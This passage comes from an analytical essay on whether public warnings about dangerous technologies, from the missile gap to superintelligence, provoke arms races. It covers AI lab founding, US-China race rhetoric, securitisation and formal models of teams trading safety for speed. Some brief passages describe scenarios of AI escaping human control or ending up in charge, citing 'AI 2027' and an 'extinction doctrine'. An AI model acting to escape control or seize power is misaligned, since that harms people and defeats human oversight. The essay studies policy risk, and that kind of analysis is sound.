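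The United States was in fact ahead in missiles. In February 1961, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, privately told reporters that there was no missile gap. In September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the real number was about four. The administration still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes that figure largely to bargaining between the White House, the Air Force and Congress. Some officers had wanted several thousand. Because Kennedy had spent years accusing his predecessor of neglecting missiles, he could hardly have ordered fewer. The alarm therefore probably raised the total, though nobody can say by how much.

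Both superpowers were already building missiles in 1957, so neither needed a warning to draw its attention to them. The warning was also false, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. The case is better evidence about claims that a rival is ahead, such as those people now make about China and AI, than about attention hazards. It also suggests that a correction may come too late, because by the time the estimate of Soviet missiles fell, the people who had raised the alarm were in office and had made promises.

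### Alarm that ended in restraint

Public alarm has also helped persuade governments to give up weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the US Army tested nerve gas nearby. Journalists and members of Congress began asking about chemical and biological weapons, and scientists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard pressed the White House to abandon the biological ones. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpile in 1970 and 1971, according to Leitenberg, before any treaty required it to.

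*A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's study of the decision, attributes it only partly to alarm. Officials doubted that germs had much military value, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for this kind of risk decades later, and these officials concluded from it that their own government should stop the work.

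The Soviet Union signed the resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but broke it. According to Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, it had been violating the convention since 1975 through a massive covert programme that outsiders discovered only between 1989 and 1992. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that US intelligence had fed Moscow false hints that a secret American programme had continued after Nixon's announcement. Soviet leaders may have believed these hints or simply wanted the weapons. In either case, the warning that helped restrain the United States did not restrain the Soviet Union.

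The ban on blinding lasers covered more countries. From the late 1980s, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swedish government warned that armies would soon have cheap portable lasers that could destroy soldiers' eyesight. Human Rights Watch publicised American work on such weapons in 1995. That October, a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled one of its portable laser systems the same month. A Chinese company had been offering a blinding laser for sale that year, so the weapons governments gave up were not purely hypothetical.

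Blinding lasers were still fairly easy to give up. Armies kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and the protocol permits devices that dazzle people temporarily. No general thought blinding lasers would decide a war, and the campaigners did not suggest it either. They talked about what it would be like for a young soldier to lose his sight for life. A listener could find that horrifying without seeing any reason to get the weapon first.

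### Warnings about superintelligence and the first AI laboratories

The closest parallel in AI involves companies rather than governments. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that warnings about superintelligent AI helped to start the companies now trying to build it. His account is mostly about introductions and money. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor calls the most important donor in Yudkowsky's circle, also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about the dangers of AI, and months later both helped to found OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, citing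 safety concerns as a reason.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has supported part of this. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which a lawsuit later made public, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The cadets at West Point had reasoned about foreign powers in much the same way. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Although Altman may have enjoyed teasing a prominent critic, he was there when OpenAI was founded, and he wrote the email before the company existed.

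The evidence that warnings drew attention to the technology is weaker for DeepMind. An investor who meets an entrepreneur at a conference may invest because of the entrepreneur, regardless of what the speakers say about extinction. Yudkowsky's circle also didn't begin with warnings. According to Arc magazine, he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 hoping to bring about superintelligence, so some of the people it attracted would have come for the technology's promise rather than its danger. Anthropic's founders were already building advanced AI at OpenAI, so nobody needed to draw their attention to it, though their fears may have added another competitor.

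It is also unclear how much later AI would have arrived without these companies. Google had a large AI group by 2012, when a neural network's success at recognising images persuaded much of the industry to invest. If Yudkowsky had written nothing, Google and others would surely have continued, but they might have taken longer to aim openly at human-level AI.

Landau-Taylor says he foresaw the problem. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in Yudkowsky's circle why they thought raising awareness would help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the objection and agreed that this outcome was plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. He now thinks the objection's one flaw was that it was "too grandiose". He and others had imagined a contest like the space race, against foreign projects, but instead American companies competed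 for profit.

He expects governments to make the same choice. If campaigners convince the US government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he writes, it will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. Biological weapons are at least a partial exception, because the United States developed them for more than two decades but then gave them up.

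Readers on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, argued at length about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, but few disputed its history. A PauseAI organiser who objected to much else in it found the history generally accurate. One reader said they had avoided posting about AI and had tried to reach people privately, partly because of the risk of accelerating it. Another recalled that worries about military use had kept most of the community away from governments until two or three years earlier. A third most wished that the community had not believed, ten years before, that governments would respond by building weapons, because people might then have tried something that worked better. If these readers are right, the people who raised the alarm did worry that their warnings could backfire, but they worried about officials and spoke fairly freely to entrepreneurs.

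Other replies were about the benefits of warning. Landau-Taylor assumes that campaigners want delay so that institutions can improve, which he thinks unlikely, but several readers said the point was to give researchers time to solve the technical problem of controlling AI. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* at the Effective Altruism Forum expected AI to cause some smaller disasters first, and thought slower progress would leave more time to learn from them. A LessWrong reader estimated that the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that suddenly cared about both could multiply safety spending far more easily than capability spending. These replies bear on whether starting OpenAI was worth it and whether a government would behave like a start-up, but they don't refute the claim that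 warnings helped to start OpenAI.

### What the cases share

In the cases where a warning seems to have encouraged pursuit, the people who heard it usually already had a rival and wanted an advantage. Al-Qaeda was at war with the United States, Ishii served an army that wanted an empire, and Altman did not want Google to get there first. They learned from the warning that something was powerful, or easy, or in an enemy's hands. They usually learned much the same thing from spies, an earlier attack or a rival's product, so the warning may have moved their interest forward by months or a few years. Interest alone did not get them far. Al-Qaeda never obtained the germs it needed, and the American and Soviet bomb programmes stayed small until someone had shown that a bomb was feasible. OpenAI's founders had money and expert researchers from the beginning, which may be why attention led most directly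 to a working technology in the AI case.

In the cases where alarm led to restraint, officials believed they could do without the weapon, but people who warn that AI will be decisive in war are telling officials that they cannot do without it.

A few famous cases cannot show how often warnings draw attention to a weapon, because warnings that nobody acted on leave few records. Leitenberg opens his article with a 1961 prediction that nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980. Hardly anyone remembers it, and nobody has traced how its readers responded. Evidence of a decision not to build a weapon is also harder to find in archives than evidence of a factory or a budget.

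To see how far this could mislead, suppose that governments heard 100 serious warnings about new weapons, ignored 90, responded to 6 by pursuing the weapon and responded to 4 by restraining it. Historians learn of all 6 pursuits, 2 of the restraints and 5 of the ignored warnings, which gives them 13 cases to study. Pursuit followed 46% of the warnings in their sample, but only 6% of all warnings. Among warnings that drew a response, pursuit appears to have followed 75% of the time, when the true rate was 60%. With the delays assumed in the earlier calculation, warnings do harm on average once pursuit makes up more than two-thirds of responses, so the missing records alone could make warnings that helped on average look harmful.

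Even a warning about the atomic bomb could fail to draw attention. In 1935 Szilard offered the British War Office a patent on the nuclear chain reaction to keep the idea secret. The War Office replied that it saw no reason to keep it secret. Historians know about the exchange because Szilard later became famous for other reasons.

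## Talk of an AI race between the United States and China

In most of the historical cases, a warning reached one government. Talk of a race between the United States and China reaches both governments, and each watches how the other responds. The claim that they are racing could therefore become true even if it was false at first.

### How talk could start a race

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is failing. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

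A race could begin in a similar way. Suppose China is putting AI into factories and hospitals and has no programme to build AGI. An American executive, sincere but mistaken, tells Congress that China is racing to AGI and that the United States must get there first. A Chinese official who reads the testimony knows that the claim about China is wrong. But he also learns that powerful Americans want to build AGI, and he advises his government to start a programme in case they succeed. China brings its best engineers and chips together, and American analysts notice. The executive takes their report to Congress, and this time his claim about China is correct.

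A foreign official could easily read some statements as threats. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman observe that such writing gives the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry about their security.

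Any of these steps can fail. The official may dismiss the testimony as a sales pitch, or his government may not have the chips. The government may also have been about to start a programme anyway, in which case the testimony did not cause it. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, people who favour racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, race talk changes little. Showing that race talk was self-fulfilling would require evidence that it led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

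### Securitisation

Merton's bank fails as soon as enough customers believe the rumour, but an arms race also needs people to vote the money and issue the orders. Securitisation theory, from international relations, addresses that step. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in 1998 that an issue becomes a security issue when people successfully talk about it as one. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts emergency measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that, besides a credible speaker, this requires legislators, voters or other people whose consent matters to accept the threat and tolerate an extraordinary response. It also suggests that abstract threats meet less resistance, because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. People who use a chatbot to write emails may doubt that it threatens the nation, but they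 have no experience of superintelligence to draw on.

Applying the theory therefore means looking in the record for an audience that could have refused and a power that the government would not normally use. The United States provides an example for each kind of threat. In October 2022, it used export controls to cut China off from advanced chips, treating a rival's access to AI as the danger. A year later, President Joe Biden treated AI itself as part of the danger when he invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training runs and safety tests.

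*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats claims about existential risk from AI as securitising moves, since they mobilise attention, authority and resources. On this view, a campaigner who says that AI could kill everyone is asking for emergency measures as much as a general who says that China is ahead. Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritisation for cases where the threat is to humanity rather than to a nation. The danger for the campaigner is that officials accept that there is an emergency but see the threat as a rival country's AI rather than AI in general.

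Word choice may make this substitution easier. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications along with policy documents. They distinguish "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" because the last two terms present the other state as an external threat and bring in military ideas and images. Chinese officials object to "cold war mentality", but He and Heeks suspect these officials have helped spread it by using the phrase so often.

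### Race rhetoric and the "dangerous fiction"

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made one of the first attempts to treat talk of an AI race as a danger separate from the race itself. They argued that even if nobody is racing, such talk leaves less room for patient discussion of what AI should be for, and it could start a real race. A real race would give competitors a reason to cut corners on safety, and conflict would become more likely whether or not anyone won. If someone won, a small group could hold great power over everybody else.

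The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Researchers can stop calling AI a race, or describe it as a shared project, and that may reduce the first danger, but it does nothing about a competitor who is cutting corners. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in November 2017, four months after China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI, accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, cited them in arguing that a race makes safety precautions less likely, whether it is real or only a narrative.

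Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger position in a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he nonetheless calls it plausible that AI could at some point let whoever is ahead keep the lead indefinitely. The fiction, in his view, is that China is racing for that lead, and it is dangerous because China could respond to the story by starting to race.

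His claim is about who says there is a race, which is easier to establish than what the Chinese government intends. A state racing in secret would also leave such talk to others. Rendall and colleagues say, slightly more cautiously, that China is not *obviously* talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold.

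### Warning against a race and urging victory

People who warn against an AI race and people who urge their country to win it tell officials many of the same things. Both say that AI could become powerful enough to decide the future of nations, that this may happen soon, and that other countries will notice. They disagree about what to do, since the first group thinks nobody should race and the second thinks losing would be worse than racing.

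Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that superintelligence will escape human control. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the balance of military power. The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its owner can control it. An official who accepts the extinction doctrine's claim about power but not its claim about control therefore ends up with the dominance doctrine.

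Some people both warn about AI and want the United States to stay ahead of China, which makes it harder to separate the two camps. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to race. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and make the AI safe. Amodei warns about AI, but he also sells it and wants to keep chips from China. Officials could hear from all of the deeply divided factions that Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described among people warning about AI, some worried about the far future, others about present harms, and others about revenue or national security.

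There is some evidence about which ideas officials pick up. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the recurring ideas in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings, which produced some of the best-known public warnings about the technology. At one hearing, the head of a company that detects fake videos agreed that action was needed but urged senators not to adopt the kind of regulation China had. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, of the Carnegie Endowment, report that one of the questions they hear most often from officials in Washington is who is winning the AI race. They would rather officials asked how to prepare for what AI will bring.

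However, officials can distinguish warnings about AI from talk of it as a prize. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable AI and calls for cooperation. A year later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limited what anyone could build, but both followed from warnings and neither described AI as a prize.

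### What prompted China's plan of 2017

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. If outside talk about AI can start a national programme, this plan should provide evidence of it.

The usual explanation begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Many experts had expected it to take another decade for a computer to do this. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who used to run Google's business in China, writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. Kai-Fu Lee calls this second match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened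 Americans in 1957. When the plan appeared, The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised the government made the same comparison about the match against Lee Sedol.

The match against Ke Jie took place less than two months before the plan came out, which is far too short a time to write a national strategy. Chinese engineers had also already been arguing for one. Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, publicly argued in 2016 for a national effort he called "AI 2.0". AlphaGo probably helped people like Pan win that argument.

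American documents also mattered. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for federal research. The Pentagon had also announced a strategy, the Third Offset, that relied on autonomous systems to preserve its military lead. *Battlefield Singularity* (Elsa Kania, 2017) shows that Chinese military writers followed these American efforts closely. The Chinese plan itself gives as a reason for acting that the major developed countries already treat AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security.

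The evidence for American policy's influence is therefore in the plan's own text, while the evidence for AlphaGo's influence comes from what advisers and observers said. Beijing noticed a working AI system and a rival government's funding, neither of which was a warning. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had been publicly warning about superintelligence since 2014, but nothing known about the drafting suggests that their warnings affected the plan. The White House report advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

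### Washington's response

Americans noticed the Chinese plan at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which a defence contractor and a think tank compared the contest to the space race. The influence of China's plans is well documented here, because American officials cited them when they asked for money and new powers.

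One such request also drew on a warning about AI. In May 2018 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, published an essay in The Atlantic about the danger that AI might undermine human reasoning. Towards the end he mentioned that other countries had made AI a national project and the United States had not. That same month James Mattis, the defense secretary, sent President Trump a memo that called for a national AI strategy, argued that the country was not keeping pace with China and, according to The New York Times, quoted Kissinger's essay. This is a rare case in which journalists have traced a warning about AI into an official's argument for pursuing it. It is only modest evidence that the warning had an effect, since Mattis was already worried about China and could have written the memo without Kissinger.

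In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. The commission opened its final report, published in March 2021, by saying that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

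The Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though this was much less than the commission wanted. Transformer discusses the increase alongside lobbying by contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI, and only the timing connects the increase with the commission's report. The evidence about the people involved is stronger. Relying on reporting by WIRED, Transformer traces the October 2022 chip controls to a few officials who had worked together in think tanks and government. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded.

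The commission urged the country to win a race, so its influence isn't evidence that warnings *against* racing backfired. Matheny's career is more suggestive, because it shows that concern about catastrophic risk and a hard line on China could coexist in one office. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, describes a broader shift. He writes that in 2021 and 2022 American officials began by asking how to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, then came to focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse it or get to AGI first. If he is right, officials replaced one threat with another, as securitisation theory would predict. But he is describing a change in mood, and the government's published reasons for the controls were weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses, with no mention of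 AGI.

ChatGPT was released a month after the controls. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington over the next two years: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep a permanent advantage. Writers on the dangers of superintelligence had been developing all three ideas for a decade or more.

### From "Situational Awareness" to the AI Action Plan

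In "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI. He expected the US government to take charge of the effort to build it. The essay reached people near power, including Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka, who recommended it online that September.

In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The recommendation makes similar claims to Aschenbrenner's essay, published five months earlier, but does not mention him, so any influence is an inference from timing. The commissioners could have found the idea elsewhere. The economist Samuel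 Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project in *Politico* in May 2023, although his was for AI *safety*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the commission had offered no real evidence that China was racing to AGI. The recommendation also had little direct effect. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the case for such a project was gaining influence but had not yet significantly affected military or industrial policy, and by the end of 2025 Congress had not created the project. The closest thing to it was the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The mission gives scientists at government laboratories AI tools and computing power for research in fields such as energy and materials, but it doesn't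 aim to build AGI.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario about the next few years that they meant as a warning. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it speculative science fiction and describes its two endings. In "Slowdown", people restrain AI in time and things turn out very well. In "Race", American leaders believe they must keep going or lose catastrophically to China, and AI ends up in charge.

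Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He also said he worried about such things and hoped the pope would provide moral leadership on AI, since the American government was not equipped to.

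This exchange is probably the best evidence that a senior official can read a detailed warning about a race and still reason like the people in the story who lose control. But it is not evidence that the warning made him want to race. In February, two months before "AI 2027" appeared, Vance had already told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If anything, he sounded less certain after reading the scenario. There is documentation that he read it, but none that it affected policy in either direction.

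The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Trump had ordered it in January, well before "AI 2027", and the White House titled it *Winning the Race*. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di describes the two countries' approaches and counts more than 90 policy recommendations in the plan's 23 pages. The plan calls for agencies to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon. It also gives some funding and attention to safety research, including work on how models reach their answers.

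The plan's known influences were mostly commercial. Companies sent the White House detailed requests. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's, where the company used the rivalry to justify requests ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. The release of a strong Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, on the day Trump took office also contributed. His AI adviser David Sacks said it proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety. Some of the officials behind the plan dismissed the idea that AGI was near. To Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology, and a government can have that goal without believing claims about superintelligence.

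The administration did not always act as if it were in a desperate race. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips, which are powerful enough for serious AI training, to approved Chinese customers. A president who thought that the first country to reach AGI would rule the others would have been very unlikely to allow this. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that Washington had not consistently adopted a racing posture.

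### What China's plans aim at

The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, is China's most comprehensive AI strategy. It covers industry, consumer goods, health care and public services, and its targets include more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Transformer points out that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and help with an ageing population. China's top planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and being first to have those technologies did not make anyone the winner.

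The Chinese government's use of computing power is harder to disguise than its written statements. A serious state project to build AGI along American lines would need huge numbers of chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted effort to gather them. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, thinks that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, which include factories and plentiful industrial data. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips than American ones, so putting all their resources into one enormous model would be a large gamble.

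Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI". A Chinese text may refer to software with many uses when an American reader takes it to mean a machine that can outthink people. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, used the term in a sentence that called for attention both to developing the technology and to preventing its risks. A reader in Washington could quote only the part about development as proof of a race.

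Some evidence does support the idea that China is racing to AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than $50 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. He and Heeks cite Chinese military writing that calls AI a focal point of competition between major powers, and the army's plans for "intelligentized warfare". Public plans would also not reveal a secret programme. However, the evidence up to the end of 2025 gave much weaker support to the claim that the Chinese state was racing to AGI than to the claim that it wanted to be strong in AI.

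### The case that warnings mattered little

One reply is that the rivalry predates talk of AI. The United States officially named China a strategic competitor in 2017, and the two disagree about Taiwan, trade and control of the South China Sea. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, as He and Heeks note, so two such rivals would compete over it even if nobody had written about superintelligence. According to a 2018 article in Defense One, any major military was unlikely to restrict its own use of a technology that was strategically important and changing so fast. On this account, the race narrative describes the competition reasonably well and exaggerates only its end point.

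The exaggeration could still matter. Critics whom He and Heeks review compare claims about Chinese AI with the missile gap, another case in which Americans overrated a rival. But their figures for China's weakness are dated. One critic's count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones predates DeepSeek's R1. Claims that began as exaggerations may have become less exaggerated because Chinese AI improved for reasons unrelated to those claims.

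The second reply is that people with something to sell spread the narrative far more than people who were afraid did. The New Yorker reported, and Transformer repeated, that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with a $249 million Pentagon deal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War".

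Several researchers think this is the narrative's main use. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race narrative a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up rules that might slow its companies because beating its rival matters more. Companies have also used the narrative to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China to support export controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world.

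However, some of the people who sell are also people who warn. Altman and Amodei have done both for years. Soon after his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion. Transformer's account also comes from people with a stake in the argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind it, so it doesn't independently confirm his thesis. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's China policy. That funder became interested in AI out of concern about catastrophic risk.

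The third reply is that Beijing seems to respond more to chips and budgets than to essays. A speaker at a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was never money but the American ban on advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction leads China to look for ways to put pressure on the United States, and Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In May 2024 China set up a state semiconductor fund of about $47 billion. Its leaders had wanted to make their own chips long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of that effort, but they are a more obvious cause than anything Aschenbrenner wrote.

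Race talk may have more effect when a government adopts it. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and it describes weaker support for caution rather than a new Chinese programme, but it is direct testimony that American race talk had an effect inside China.

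The third reply also leaves room for an indirect effect. If Beijing reacts to chip controls, Washington's reasons for imposing and tightening them matter. According to Transformer, one reason was fear that China would reach AGI first. The people who had warned for years that the first superintelligence could give its owner control of the world did not, as a group, ask for export controls, and some wanted cooperation with China instead. But their warnings may have supplied one of the reasons for the policy that Beijing noticed most. The officials involved have not published their deliberations, so it is unclear how much that reason weighed against ordinary military concerns.

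## What formal models say about information and racing

Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without the warnings, but a formal model can change a single belief, such as how far ahead a rival is or how bad it would be to lose, and show how a rational competitor would respond. The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, which deserve as much attention.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

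In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues model several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 1 scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.1.

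The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. The team that won with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of a working AI and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI. At enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. An American official who thinks Chinese control of AI would be as bad as AI escaping everyone's control has an enmity of 1.

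Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level *s*. To overtake, the team behind must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the team behind gets 1 − *e*, so giving way is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It gives way as long as

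*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to win with as little risk as possible, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front. That level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader tried 0.5 instead, the team behind could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat by an enemy. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. When the teams are tied, neither takes any precautions.

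Armstrong and colleagues also work out the overall risk, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
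| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in, and in many of them a small cut in safety would not change who wins. But a team that knows a rival is just behind can see that such a cut might decide the race.

The other two columns are harder to rank. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks if their capabilities are close. This makes public information less safe when capability varies widely (µ = 2), but at µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, public information is safer.

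More competitors usually make disaster more likely. When µ is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody's capability is known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of knowing more an information hazard, but the information in their model is about who is ahead. Their result applies much better to a leaked test score or a spy's report than to a speech about the dangers of superintelligence.

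### When the better team might not win

In this model the highest score always wins, even by a thousandth of a point. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their players are two states building a dangerous military technology, with the same choice of safety level and the same payoffs as before. The difference is a number *m*, called decisiveness, which sets how much a lead in performance (capability minus safety) improves a state's chance of winning:

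chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

If *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win the race, even if one has a performance lead. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 10. Research on something entirely new would have a low *m*, because nobody knows which efforts will succeed. Research to improve an existing weapon would have a high *m*.

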